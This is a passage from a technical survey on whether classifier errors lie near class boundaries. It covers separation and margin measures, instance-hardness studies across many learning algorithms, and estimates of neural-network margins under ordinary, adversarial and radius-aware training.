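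This formula gives the exact separation only in simple cases, although Chouraqui and colleagues state that it always does. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) had already derived the same expression in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* and shown that in general it is only a lower bound. For example, if we add a second A example at (0, −1), the formula still gives 0.67, because the bisector between the new example and the B is also 0.67 away. But the old tie at (0.6, −0.3) is only 0.92 from the new A, so a point there is now classified as A. The nearest tie is now at (0.75, 0), which is 1.25 from all three examples, so the true separation is 0.75.

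Wang and colleagues compute the exact distance by solving one optimization problem for each rival. Each solution is the shortest move that brings the input at least as close to that rival as to every example of the input's own class, and the exact distance is the length of the shortest of these moves. An MNIST digit has about 54,000 rivals, but they use the lower bound to rule out nearly all of them in advance, leaving an average of 2.5 problems to solve. On 100 test digits that a nearest-neighbour classifier got right, the exact distance averaged 1.491 and the lower bound 1.370, about 8% less.

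They also tested a shortcut from earlier work, which moves the input straight toward an example of another class until the label changes. This overestimates the distance, because the shortest path to a label change usually doesn't lead toward any one example. In our original example, moving straight toward B reaches the tie at a distance of 0.75 instead of 0.67. On the MNIST digits, the shortcut gave an average distance of 1.851.

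Calculating separation for every input is slow, because the formula compares many pairs of training examples. Chouraqui and colleagues therefore also define fast-separation, which needs only two distances:

fast-separation(x) = [distance to the nearest other class − distance to the predicted class] / 2.

Fast-separation is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 in the example, and −0.5 if the model outputs B. Its absolute value is never larger than that of the true separation. If we move a safe input by a distance s, the triangle inequality implies that its distance to the predicted class grows by at most s and its distance to the nearest other class shrinks by at most s. The gap between the two distances therefore shrinks by at most 2s, so the input stays closer to the predicted class as long as s is less than half the original gap. The same argument with the classes swapped covers dangerous inputs.

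The argument works for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, but the bisector formula works only for straight-line distance. In *A Geometric Method for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Real-time*, Chouraqui, Cohen and colleagues (2022) timed the approximation on a laptop. It processed 22 to 47 inputs per second on four image collections and about 7 per second on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small color photographs.

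### When the measures disagree

The next table keeps the input at (0, 0) with the prediction A, and moves the two training examples.

| A example | B example | Trust score | Fast-separation | Separation | Surprise adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| (100, 0) | (101, 0) | 1.01 | 0.5 | 100.5 | 100 |

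The trust score and fast-separation depend only on the two distances from the input, so neither changes across the first three rows. Separation also depends on direction. It equals fast-separation when the input lies directly between the two examples, and in these rows it is three times as large when both examples lie on the same side of the input.

Surprise adequacy ranks the rows in the opposite order from separation. The input with A at (1, 0) is the safest of the first three by separation, because it lies beyond A on the side away from B. Surprise adequacy rates it the most surprising, because the A example is as close to B as it is to the input. Kim and colleagues say their ratio gives a sense of how close an input is to the class boundary, but in this arrangement the ratio is higher for inputs farther from the boundary.

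The input in the last row is unlike either training example. Its separation is very large because it would have to move 100.5 before B became the nearer class, but its trust score is close to 1, which marks the prediction as doubtful. So a large separation can mean either that an input is typical of its class or that it lies on the predicted class's side but far from all the training examples.

A change of scale also affects the measures differently. The table below uses the original example, with A at (0, 1) and B at (2, 0).

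| Measure | Model outputs A | Model outputs B | Model outputs A, all distances doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust score | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Surprise adequacy (lower is more familiar) | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Separation | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.34 |
| Fast-separation | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

A trust score of 2 means the same thing on any scale because it is a ratio, but to interpret a separation of 0.67 we need to know how far apart inputs usually are in that dataset.

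Stretching only one feature changes all four measures. If the second feature is a length and is recorded in half-metres instead of metres, the A example moves from (0, 1) to (0, 2), which is as far from the input as the B example. The trust score drops from 2 to 1, and both separations drop to 0, which Chouraqui and colleagues count as dangerous. The choice of units matters mostly for tables, whose columns have different units. Pixels share one scale, and the definition of separation assumes that inputs are already in a common format.

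### Distance to the model's own boundary

Unlike the measures above, margin is the distance from an input to the model's own boundary. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018) notes that in input space, this distance has an exact formula for a support vector machine, whose boundary is flat, but not for a deep network. Researchers therefore approximate it. A common method treats the network as linear near the input, and *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this approximation.

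In feature space no such approximation is necessary, because the last step of most neural networks is linear. The network represents the input as a list of features z. For each class c, it multiplies the features by weights w_c and adds a constant b_c to get the score w_c · z + b_c. It then outputs the class with the highest score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, but it doesn't change their order, so it doesn't move the boundary (Yousefzadeh, 2022, *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*).

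The distance follows in the same way as the distance to the bisector. The gap between the scores of the predicted class p and another class c is

gap = (w_p − w_c) · z + (b_p − b_c).

If z moves in a straight line, the gap changes at a constant rate. The gap closes fastest when z moves directly against w_p − w_c, and it then falls by ‖w_p − w_c‖ per unit moved, where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers (the square root of the sum of its squares). The two classes therefore tie after a distance of

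gap / ‖w_p − w_c‖.

For example, suppose a network has two features and three classes, with the following weights and all the constants at zero. For a drawing with features (5, 2), the network outputs 4.

| Class | Weights | Score | Gap to the top score | Length of weight difference | Distance to the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 0) | 15 | – | – | – |
| 7 | (2, 0) | 10 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | (0, 4) | 8 | 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

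Class 7 has the second-highest score, but the nearest boundary is the one with class 9. The weights for 4 and 9 differ a lot, so a small move in feature space changes the gap between their scores quickly. To find the margin in feature space, we have to calculate the distance to the boundary with every other class and take the smallest, which is 1.4 here.

Liu and Qin (2023) prove in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* that the formula is exact for the nearest boundary and a lower bound for the other classes. In our example, 4 and 7 tie with a score of 0 after a move of 5, at (0, 2). But 9 scores 8 there, so the network would output 9. The features have to move 5.39, to (0, 0), before 7 ties for first place. The formula's relative error was below 1.5% when checked against a slow search for the true distance. The search took about 992 milliseconds per image, while adding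 the formula to the network's normal run took no measurable extra time, because the network has already computed the scores and the weight differences never change.

Many networks produce only non-negative features. For these, Yousefzadeh requires the tie to have non-negative features too. If the formula's nearest tie has a negative feature, the true distance is longer than the formula gives.

With only two classes, the length of the weight difference is the same for every input. Ranking predictions by distance in feature space therefore gives the same order as ranking them by score gap or by softmax confidence, which depends only on the gap when there are two classes. So distance can't distinguish errors from correct predictions any better than confidence can. With three or more classes the orders can differ, because each pair of classes has its own weight difference.

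Distances in feature space depend on scale, as separation does. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* gives the example of multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's weights by the same constant. If we double the features in our example and halve the last layer's weights, the scores stay at 15, 10 and 8 and the network gives the same answers, but the distance to the boundary with 9 doubles from 1.4 to 2.8. We can therefore compare margins in feature space between inputs to one network, but not between networks unless we correct for scale.

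Liu and Qin divide the distance from an input's features to the class boundaries by the distance from those features to the training set's average features. They do this because they found that inputs with features far from the average also tend to lie far from the boundaries. Doubling the features also leaves the ratio unchanged, since both distances double.

A large margin in feature space also doesn't directly guarantee that a drawing has a large margin in input space. Yousefzadeh shows that the network assigns the same class to every point in feature space whose distance from the input is less than the margin, but a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way.

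## Do different learning algorithms fail on the same in-between inputs?

When several algorithms learn from the same data, they are more likely to share errors caused by class overlap than errors caused by a misplaced boundary. Where classes overlap, every good classifier picks the more probable class, so they all misclassify the inputs from the less probable one. A misplaced boundary is more often specific to one algorithm, though all of them may misplace it in the same way if the training set lacks some kind of example.

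In the bell-curve example, with class A centred at −1 and class B at +1, suppose one algorithm puts its boundary at 0.5 and another at −0.5. Each misclassifies 18.8% of inputs. The algorithms disagree on the 24% of inputs that fall between the two boundaries, so exactly one of them is wrong on each. Both are wrong on only 6.7% of inputs, which are the class A inputs above 0.5 and the class B inputs below −0.5. In this example, the inputs that only one algorithm gets wrong are therefore closer to the tie at 0 than the inputs that both get wrong.

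### Nine algorithms on 190,000 inputs

In *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity* (2014), Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier counted how often a varied group of algorithms misclassified each of more than 190,000 inputs. The inputs came from 64 data sets, 57 of them from the UCI repository, a public collection that researchers often use for tests.

To choose the algorithms, they started with 20 common ones and measured how often each pair gave different predictions. They grouped those that mostly agreed and took one from each group, which left nine:

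- a neural network
- a random forest (many decision trees that vote)
- a single decision tree
- naive Bayes, which weighs each feature as if it were independent of the others
- two algorithms that learn lists of rules
- three algorithms that compare an input with nearby training examples

They split each data set into ten parts, trained each algorithm on nine and tested it on the tenth, until every part had served as the test set. They did this five times with different splits, so nearly every input received 45 predictions, all from models that had not seen it in training.

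An input's instance hardness is the share of these predictions that are wrong, so an input with 18 wrong predictions out of 45 has a hardness of 0.4. Smith and colleagues also used a score-based version, one minus the average score the algorithms give to the input's true class.

All nine algorithms were right every time on 38.3% of inputs. At least one algorithm erred at least once on the other 61.7%, but in about 72% of those cases fewer than half of the algorithms misclassified the input. At least half of the algorithms misclassified 17.5% of all inputs, and all nine misclassified 2.3%.

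Still, the algorithms failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Nine algorithms that each erred independently on 30% of inputs would all fail on about 0.002% of them. Some of the gap arises because some data sets are harder than others. For example, the neural network misclassified 74% of the inputs in a data set about the age of abalone, a kind of shellfish, and nine independent algorithms with that error rate would all fail on about 6.5% of inputs.

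### Which measures track hardness

To find out why some inputs are hard, Smith and colleagues computed nine measures for every input and correlated each one with hardness. They used a rank correlation, whose strength is 1 if a measure orders the inputs exactly as hardness does and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table omits the signs of the correlations because some measures rise with hardness and others fall.

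| Measure | What it captures | Correlation with hardness | Correlation with score-based hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-disagreeing neighbours (kDN) | share of the nearest examples with a different label | 0.830 | 0.875 |
| Class likelihood | how typical the feature values are of the input's own class | 0.670 | 0.782 |
| Class likelihood difference | the same, minus the value for the best-fitting other class | 0.660 | 0.767 |
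| Disjunct size | size of the input's group in a very detailed decision tree | 0.547 | 0.615 |
| Minority value | how much rarer the input's class is than the commonest one | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| Disjunct class percentage | share of the input's group in a simpler tree with the same label | 0.475 | 0.540 |
| Tree depth, detailed tree | number of questions needed to reach the input's group | 0.475 | 0.513 |
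| Class balance | size of the input's class compared with an even split | 0.436 | 0.425 |
| Tree depth, simpler tree | as above | 0.324 | 0.341 |
| All nine combined | weighted sum | 0.885 | 0.938 |

The three measures that correlate most strongly with hardness all use every feature to compare an input with its own class and with other classes. Smith and colleagues conclude that class overlap is "a principal contributor to instance hardness". However, disjunct class percentage, which they also count as an overlap measure, correlates with hardness less strongly than the rarity of the input's class does.

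The overall figures also don't show how much the results varied between data sets. kDN had the strongest correlation of any single measure on more than half of them, but its correlation ranged from 0.935 on one data set to 0.085 on a mushroom data set whose examples the algorithms almost never misclassified.

### Does a high correlation mean that the classes overlap?

kDN uses the input's true label, and so does hardness, since an error is a mismatch with that label. This alone can produce a strong correlation without any inputs between classes. Suppose two groups of drawings lie far apart and a clerk swaps 5% of the labels at random. About 95% of the neighbours of a swapped drawing disagree with its label, and every sensible algorithm gets it "wrong". For the other drawings, about 5% of neighbours disagree and the algorithms make no errors. kDN would then identify every error perfectly,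 although no drawing lies between the groups.

The balance-scale data set shows that kDN can track hardness closely even when every label is right and the classes don't overlap. Each input describes a pair of scales by the weight on each side and its distance from the middle, and the class is whether the scales tip left, tip right or balance. Comparing weight times distance on the two sides always gives the correct class, so the best possible error rate is zero. Yet kDN's correlation with score-based hardness was 0.935, the highest of any data set. The set has only 625 inputs, so an input near the true boundary often has neighbours from the other side.

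A high kDN means that labels change over short distances, which can happen because the classes overlap or because a sharp boundary runs between sparse examples. The results of Smith and colleagues fit both explanations. The most direct sign of overlap is inputs with identical features but different classes, and they found only 204 of these, about 0.1% of the total. But tables with many columns rarely contain exact duplicates, so the classes may overlap far more than this count suggests.

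Three of the nine algorithms use nearby examples themselves, which could make a neighbour-based measure look better than it is. But kDN's correlation with errors averaged 0.64 for those three and 0.65 for the other six, which largely rules this out. Individual correlations ranged from 0.545 for naive Bayes to 0.716 for an algorithm that compares inputs with stored examples. All of these are below the 0.830 for the whole group, partly because a single algorithm can be wrong on an input at most five times, which leaves many inputs tied.

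Some inputs are often misclassified even though most of their neighbours have the same label. One input in a data set on colon tissue was misclassified in 84% of predictions, although only 46% of its neighbours had a different label. For one input in a data set on software defects, the figures were 91% and 37%.

### Border points and outliers

Smith and colleagues illustrate the kinds of hard input with a sketch of two classes in a plane. Border points lie in the strip where the classes meet, and they are harder to classify than ordinary points. Outliers lie far from the rest of their class. Almost every algorithm will misclassify an outlier that sits among examples of the other class, but will correctly classify one that is far from all other points and on its own class's side. Another point is hard only for algorithms that draw straight boundaries, because separating it from the other class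 takes a curve.

Smith and colleagues compared how hard inputs were to classify with the scores of an outlier detector that measures how sparse an input's surroundings are. In their examples, the detector gave four inputs at least a 96% probability of being outliers, yet the algorithms misclassified each of them at most 7% of the time. Every algorithm misclassified another five inputs in every round, and the detector gave four of those a probability of 26% or less. Because these cases were picked as illustrations, they show that unusual inputs can be easy to classify and hard inputs can look ordinary, but not how often either happens.

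Learning algorithms should misclassify an input at an exact tie between classes about half the time if their boundaries fall on either side of it. They misclassify an input deep inside the wrong class nearly every time, so a list of the hardest inputs will tend to start with outliers and mislabeled examples, followed by border points.

A score that doesn't use the true label can't find the outliers this way. Active learning, which chooses the inputs a person should label next, provides such scores, including the gap between the probabilities of a model's two most likely classes and the amount of disagreement among several models. Smith and colleagues found that these scores pick out border points as the hardest inputs but miss outliers, and that they don't correlate highly with hardness. The scores' absolute correlations with kDN ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. A classifier in use has only label-free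 scores, so kDN's 0.830 is little evidence of whether a distance could detect errors.

Paiva, Moreno and colleagues (2022), in *Relating Instance Hardness to Classification Performance in a Dataset*, place each input of a data set on a two-dimensional map based on hardness measures like those above, so two inputs can be neighbours without having similar features. Rodrigues, Barros and colleagues, in *Analyzing datasets under Instance Space Analysis framework*, extended the mapping software and applied it to records of 5,156 people in a Brazilian city who had tested positive for COVID-19. The task was to predict who would later go to hospital from their age, sex, symptoms and existing illnesses.

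Rodrigues and colleagues explain the positions of one easy input and one hard input on the map. The easy input's nearest neighbours all share its label, while none of the hard input's do. They consider the hard input probably noisy, with features that fit the opposite class better. Most of the harder inputs lie near the edges of the map, and earlier work had found that those at the far left were mislabeled. The hardest inputs in these records therefore seem to lie among inputs of the opposite class rather than halfway between the two outcomes.

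*A dual granular balanced deep forest model for effective drug combination prediction* similarly sorts inputs into stable, critical and failure groups by their hardness. Its models persistently misclassify the failures, which the paper describes as often being noise or outliers.

If many hard examples are noise, removing them from the training set should improve accuracy. Smith and colleagues dropped training examples with a score-based hardness above 0.7 and tested on all inputs, including the dropped ones. Average accuracy over the nine algorithms and 52 data sets rose from 78.0% to 79.7%. With a threshold of 0.9, which removes only the hardest examples, it rose to 78.6%. These gains are probably somewhat too high, because the hardness values came from models that had seen the labels of the test inputs. The improvement also doesn't show whether the dropped examples had wrong labels or merely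 unusual ones.

### Inputs from rare classes

Inputs from smaller classes are harder to classify on average. Smith and colleagues found an average score-based hardness of 0.16 for inputs from the largest class in each data set and 0.41 for the rest, and an average kDN of 0.17 and 0.35. Class size can matter even when inputs have similar surroundings. For each of two inputs in a chess data set, 64% of the neighbours had a different label, but the algorithms misclassified the one from the largest class 24% of the time and the one from a smaller class 49% of the time. Smith and colleagues conclude that class imbalance worsens the effects of overlap but doesn't cause errors by itself.

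Part of the link between rarity and kDN is arithmetic. If one of two classes makes up 10% of the data and the features carry no information about the label, about 90% of the neighbours of each of its members will belong to the other class, giving a kDN of about 0.9. If the two classes were equally common, the kDN would be about 0.5.

In software defect prediction, the rare class is usually the one that matters. Wan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Data Complexity*, studied over 33,000 pieces of code from 36 data sets. The classifier has to predict whether each piece contains a defect, using measurements such as the code's complexity. Wan and colleagues chose 11 algorithms from 25 candidates by the same grouping method as Smith and colleagues, but also tuned each algorithm's settings and added synthetic examples of the rarer class to the training data.

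On average, 47% of a defective piece's neighbours had the other label, compared with 12% for a sound piece. Wan and colleagues also found that inputs the algorithms got wrong more than 70% of the time had an average kDN (the share of neighbours with a different label) of 0.545, compared with 0.108 for inputs they got wrong less than 30% of the time. Inputs between classes would give an average near one half, but so could a mixture of outliers with values near 1 and inputs whose neighbours mostly share their label. Wan and colleagues conclude that class overlap is the main factor in this field as well.

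### How much depends on the model

The two studies agree on roughly how many inputs are hard for most algorithms, but not on how many are hard or easy for all of them.

| Share of inputs | Smith and colleagues, nine algorithms | Wan and colleagues, eleven algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Every prediction right | 38.3% | 5.4% |
| Wrong at least half the time | 17.5% | 21.3% |
| Every prediction wrong | 2.3% | 0.04% |

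In the software data, only about 13 of the 33,000 inputs were misclassified by every algorithm in every round. The data sets differ, but the choice of algorithms probably matters too, since one erratic algorithm can prevent a unanimous result, whether right or wrong. The middle row is less sensitive to a single erratic algorithm. A count of inputs that "all algorithms get wrong" therefore depends on the chosen algorithms as well as the data.

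How closely errors follow an input's neighbours also depends on the algorithm. The next table gives kDN's correlation with the errors of individual algorithms in Wan and colleagues' study.

| Algorithm | Defective code | Sound code |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.734 | 0.519 |
| Random forest | 0.724 | 0.499 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Neural network | 0.558 | 0.465 |
| Logistic regression | 0.513 | 0.379 |
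| Support vector machine | 0.491 | 0.100 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.440 | 0.132 |

A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier work quite differently, but both make local decisions, and their errors track kDN about equally well. Naive Bayes and logistic regression summarize each class with a few numbers, so they can misclassify an input whose neighbours all share its label. The support vector machine's figures may instead be low because Wan and colleagues stopped its training after at most 200 steps, which may have been too early. On the hospital records, Rodrigues and colleagues found that the algorithm predicted to do best was nearly always a support vector machine in the easy regions of the map, but varied from input to input in the hardest region. Where every algorithm does badly, though, which one does slightly better may be mostly chance.

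Different language models do worst on the same class. *GeoHard* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports results for three models of different designs, trained on eight data sets with three classes each. In five of the sets, texts are labeled positive, neutral or negative. In the other three, pairs of sentences are labeled by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither, which is also called neutral. Each class had the same number of inputs, so rarity could not explain the results. Each class was scored by F1, which combines the share of its members that a model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct.

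The neutral class had the lowest F1 in all 24 pairings of model and data set. It was also the hardest class for two larger language models that Cai and colleagues prompted with instructions or examples on two of the sentence-pair sets. Human annotators disagreed most about neutral on the same two sets.

When texts are classified by opinion, the neutral class lies between the other classes by definition. Cai and colleagues tested whether it also lies between them in the feature space of a separate language model. Their measure adds the spread of a class to its closeness to the centres of the other classes, and it needs no trained classifier. Its correlation with the classes' F1 averaged 0.885 over the eight datasets, compared with 0.26 to 0.29 for three measures computed for each input and then combined by class. Each dataset's correlation rests on only three classes, and three unrelated pairs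 of numbers would have a correlation above 0.885 about 15% of the time, so the average over eight datasets is much better evidence than any single correlation.

On the five opinion sets, closeness to the other centres alone correlated with F1 at 0.97 or more. On one of the sentence-pair sets, that correlation was only 0.15, while the spread of the classes correlated with F1 at 0.98, so a class there seems to be hard because its members are so varied.

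These results are for whole classes, so they don't show that the models failed on the same texts. The models also differed in how much worse they did on neutral texts. On one opinion set, RoBERTa-Large scored 86.1 on neutral and 93.0 on positive, while Flan-T5-Large scored 77.3 and 87.3.

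## Do neural networks err more often near their own decision boundary?

The image classifiers that researchers have measured err more often near their own decision boundaries. The images a network gets wrong typically lie several times closer to its boundary than the images it gets right. The theory doesn't guarantee this for images, because a network's boundary runs close to almost all of them.

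### Estimating the margin

Finding an image's exact margin in input space requires a pixel change that makes the top two classes tie and a proof that no smaller change would do so. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) for a digit classifier with fewer than 100 hidden units, using a program that proves properties of neural networks. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and at the time such proofs worked only for networks with a few hundred units. Even on this small network, only 38 of 90 searches finished when they measured a change by its largest effect on any one pixel.

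For larger networks, researchers have to approximate. The simplest substitute is the gap between the top two scores, but *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) notes that a larger gap doesn't necessarily mean a larger distance. A common method called DeepFool also takes into account how strongly the scores react to the pixels:

1. At the current image, compute each class's score and the rate at which it changes with each pixel.
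2. Assume that these rates stay constant. The distance to a tie with another class is then the score gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' lists of rates, as in feature space.
3. Move to the nearest of these ties and repeat until the network's output changes.

Suppose the input is a single number x, currently 5, and the predicted class's lead over the other class is x² − 1. The classes tie at x = 1, so the margin is 4. At x = 5 the lead is 24 and shrinks at a rate of 10 per unit moved, so the first step is 24/10 = 2.4. This brings x to 2.6, where the lead is 5.76 and the rate is 5.2, so the second step is 1.11. Two more steps bring the total distance to 3.92 and then 4.00, and a slight overshoot takes the input across the boundary. Stopping after one step would give a margin estimate of 2.4.

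DeepFool ends at a point with a different label, so that point's distance from the original input is an upper bound on the margin. With many pixels, this bound can be too large. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) points out that DeepFool looks for the boundary quickly, but nothing in the method keeps it close to the original image. Other attacks also overestimate the margin. In the searches that finished, Carlini and colleagues found that the smallest change was on average about 12% smaller than the one a strong attack had found, and in many cases 30% or 40% smaller.

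A single-step estimate of the distance to the boundary can be too short, so it is not an upper bound. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes and searched directly for the nearest point to each image where the network scored the two classes equally. The single-step estimate was too short by a factor of about 2 for images very near the boundary, and by a factor of up to 20 or more for others. The step's direction was much more accurate than its length. Moving in that direction until the predicted class changed gave distances that averaged 1.06 times those from the direct search, although for 7% of images the move left the range of valid images first.

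These methods all rely on how the output changes as the pixels change. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, found that in networks trained far past their best test performance, this change is so small at points far from the boundary that the computer often rounds it to zero. An attack then has no direction to follow and may miss a boundary that a better search would find.

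### Margins during training

Mickisch and colleagues used DeepFool to track margins while small networks trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of grey-scale pictures of clothing. After each pass through the training data, they estimated the margins of 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images.

Misclassified images lay clearly closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones at every stage of training shown. Training images were no farther from the boundary than test images. Average margins rose sharply after the first pass and then shrank, even while the test error was still falling.

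Within a single network, images with smaller margins are misclassified more often, but across stages of training, a smaller average margin goes with higher accuracy. The average margin therefore can't be used to measure a network's reliability, at least not while the network is still learning.

Mickisch and colleagues marked the paper as work in progress. Its abstract also mentions CIFAR-10, but according to a notice at the end, those results will come in a later version. They plotted the margins of correctly and incorrectly classified images but didn't calculate how well the margin separates the two groups. An accurate digit classifier also makes few errors, so the sample of misclassified images is small.

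*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) reports a similar pattern using a different measure of difficulty, prediction depth, which is roughly how many layers a network needs before its internal representation of an input settles on the final answer. Inputs whose representations settled late had smaller margins on average. The margins are one-step estimates, which can be far too short, but the paper compares groups of inputs to the same networks.

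### What adversarial training does to margins

Yan and Weng (2025), in *RAT*, use the margin as a score for detecting errors, calling it the robust radius and measuring it as the largest change to any one pixel. They found smaller radii among misclassified images in two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. They found the same on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches. For the transformer, they show only the two distributions of radii and give no detection results.

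Yan and Weng also measured what happens when training moves the boundary. Adversarial training slightly alters each training image to make the network's loss (its penalty for a bad answer) as large as possible, then trains the network on the altered image. This pushes the boundary away from the images. They also tried the reverse, altering each image to make the loss as small as possible. The table gives median radii for a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, in units of 0.0001.

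| Training | Correct images | Wrong images | Ratio | AUROC of the radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.91 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 0.829 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 6.8 | 0.825 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.825 |

After adversarial training, the typical misclassified image had a radius of 4.91, more than half that of a typical correctly classified image in the ordinary network. A threshold that worked well for one network would therefore fail for the other. AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, hardly changed. A radius signals an error when it is small compared with those of other inputs to the same network.

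An AUROC of 0.83 also means that a randomly chosen misclassified image has a larger radius than a randomly chosen correctly classified one about 17% of the time, so the two groups overlap despite the fivefold difference between their medians.

All these distances are tiny. On the usual 0-to-1 brightness scale, neighbouring levels in an ordinary image file are about 0.0039 apart. Changing every pixel by less than a quarter of that gap was enough to flip the ordinary network's answer on half of the images it had classified correctly.

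Other studies agree that adversarial training lengthens margins:

- Carlini and colleagues proved it for their small digit classifier. On the 35 cases where the search finished for both versions, the smallest successful change averaged 0.039 with ordinary training and 0.165 with adversarial training, about 4.2 times as much.
- Mickisch and colleagues found average margins on MNIST nearly twice as large as with ordinary training. The margins of wrongly classified images still shrank as training went on.
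- *Not So Robust After All* (2023) reports that the mean distance for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 was still smaller than the changes it had been trained to resist. The paper used DeepFool, so the true mean may be smaller still.

Yan and Weng explain the unchanged AUROC by saying that adversarial training extends the radii of correctly and incorrectly classified images alike. Their results on a larger network don't fit this explanation. For a WRN-28, a wider convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the radius's AUROC from 0.926 to 0.955, and the reversed version raised it to 0.950. Training can evidently change the order of the radii as well as their size, and a change in order can't be detected from medians alone.

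### Radius against softmax confidence

If the network classifies a training image correctly, Yan and Weng's method, radius-aware training, alters the image to raise the loss, as in adversarial training. If the network misclassifies the image, the method alters it to lower the loss, so a mistake adds little to the loss when a slightly different image would have been classified correctly. The aim is to move correctly classified images away from the boundary while leaving misclassified ones near it.

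Their main comparison changes both the training and the score, but we can look at each change separately in their results for the WRN-28 on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC, followed by AURC in thousandths (lower is better).

| Training | Softmax confidence | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.898; 4.43 | 0.926; 4.08 |
| Radius-aware | 0.937; 2.36 | 0.959; 1.60 |

Using the radius on the ordinary network reduces AURC by about 8%. Changing the training but keeping softmax confidence reduces it by 47%, and changing the training and using the radius reduces it by 64%. So most of the improvement on this network comes from the training, and the radius helps more once the training has changed.

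Radius-aware training also includes Mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. On this network, Mixup alone reached an AUROC of 0.934, close to the 0.937 that radius-aware training reached with softmax confidence. On the other CIFAR-10 network, Mixup alone scored 0.899 and radius-aware training scored 0.941, so Mixup can't account for the whole gain.

A fair comparison applies both scores to the same network, as the next table does for the five networks with radius-aware training.

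| Image collection | Network | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, radius | AURC, softmax | AURC, radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-28 | 0.937 | 0.959 | 2.36 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 0.941 | 0.948 | 3.77 | 3.60 |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-28 | 0.894 | 0.893 | 41.1 | 39.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-110 | 0.869 | 0.864 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.868 | 0.847 | 65.0 | 71.9 |

The radius did better on CIFAR-10, about equally well on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and worse on ImageNet. On ImageNet it also did worse than the ordinary network's softmax confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.864. The radius may lose its advantage as the number of classes grows, but the datasets also differ in image size and the networks in accuracy, so five results aren't enough to identify the reason.

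The new training had little effect on accuracy, which rose from 97.55% to 97.60% for the WRN-28 on CIFAR-10 and from 76.2% to 77.3% on ImageNet, and fell from 96.4% to 95.7% for the ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10.

Detecting errors doesn't require an accurate radius. Yan and Weng compared five ways of estimating it on the same WRN-28, and the AUROCs ranged only from 0.957 to 0.965. Their fastest method picks one direction based on how the network responds to changes in the pixels, then extrapolates the scores along it. It processed 825 images per second, against 6 for DeepFool and 952 for softmax confidence. Overestimating the radius by about the same factor for every image doesn't change the order of the images.

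### Why training may pull the boundary towards errors

Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the training process puts errors near the boundary. The loss is large for misclassified training images, so training moves the boundary towards them. They found that most images misclassified after one pass through the training data had also been misclassified after the previous pass, which is consistent with the boundary approaching the same images step by step. Once the boundary passes an image, the image is classified correctly but still has a tiny margin.

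This applies directly only to training images, because the loss doesn't include test images. The boundary can come closer to a misclassified test image in this way only if the test image resembles training images that the network misclassifies during training.

Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023), in *The Missing Margin*, studied networks trained until they fit nearly every training label, including wrong ones. They gave random wrong labels to 20% of the MNIST training digits, or to 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, and after training searched for the boundary point nearest to each of 10,000 training images. The mislabeled images had much smaller margins than the correctly labeled ones, even though the network gave each of them its assigned label. Larger networks had larger margins for every kind of image, but the difference remained.

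They suggest that this happens because mislabeled images lie close to correctly labeled ones. If a clerk labels a 4 as a 9, the image still lies among other 4s, so the network has to create a small region of "9" around it to fit the label. A new 4 that falls in this region will be misclassified, and its margin will be small because the region is small. Errors can therefore lie near the model's boundary even when they are deep inside their true class.

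Theunissen and colleagues also replaced some training images with random noise and kept the labels. These images had small margins too, but they barely affected accuracy on new images. An input can therefore have a small margin because it is unlike the rest of the data, not because its class is in doubt. The researchers suggest that training puts little pressure on the network to enlarge the margin around such images.

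### The model's boundary and the true one

Nobody knows where the true boundary between classes runs for natural photographs, so Kindermans and Staats (2022, *When adversarial examples are excusable*) made images for which they could calculate it. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A short list of numbers determines the curve, so they could change those numbers gradually and recompute the correct answer at each step.

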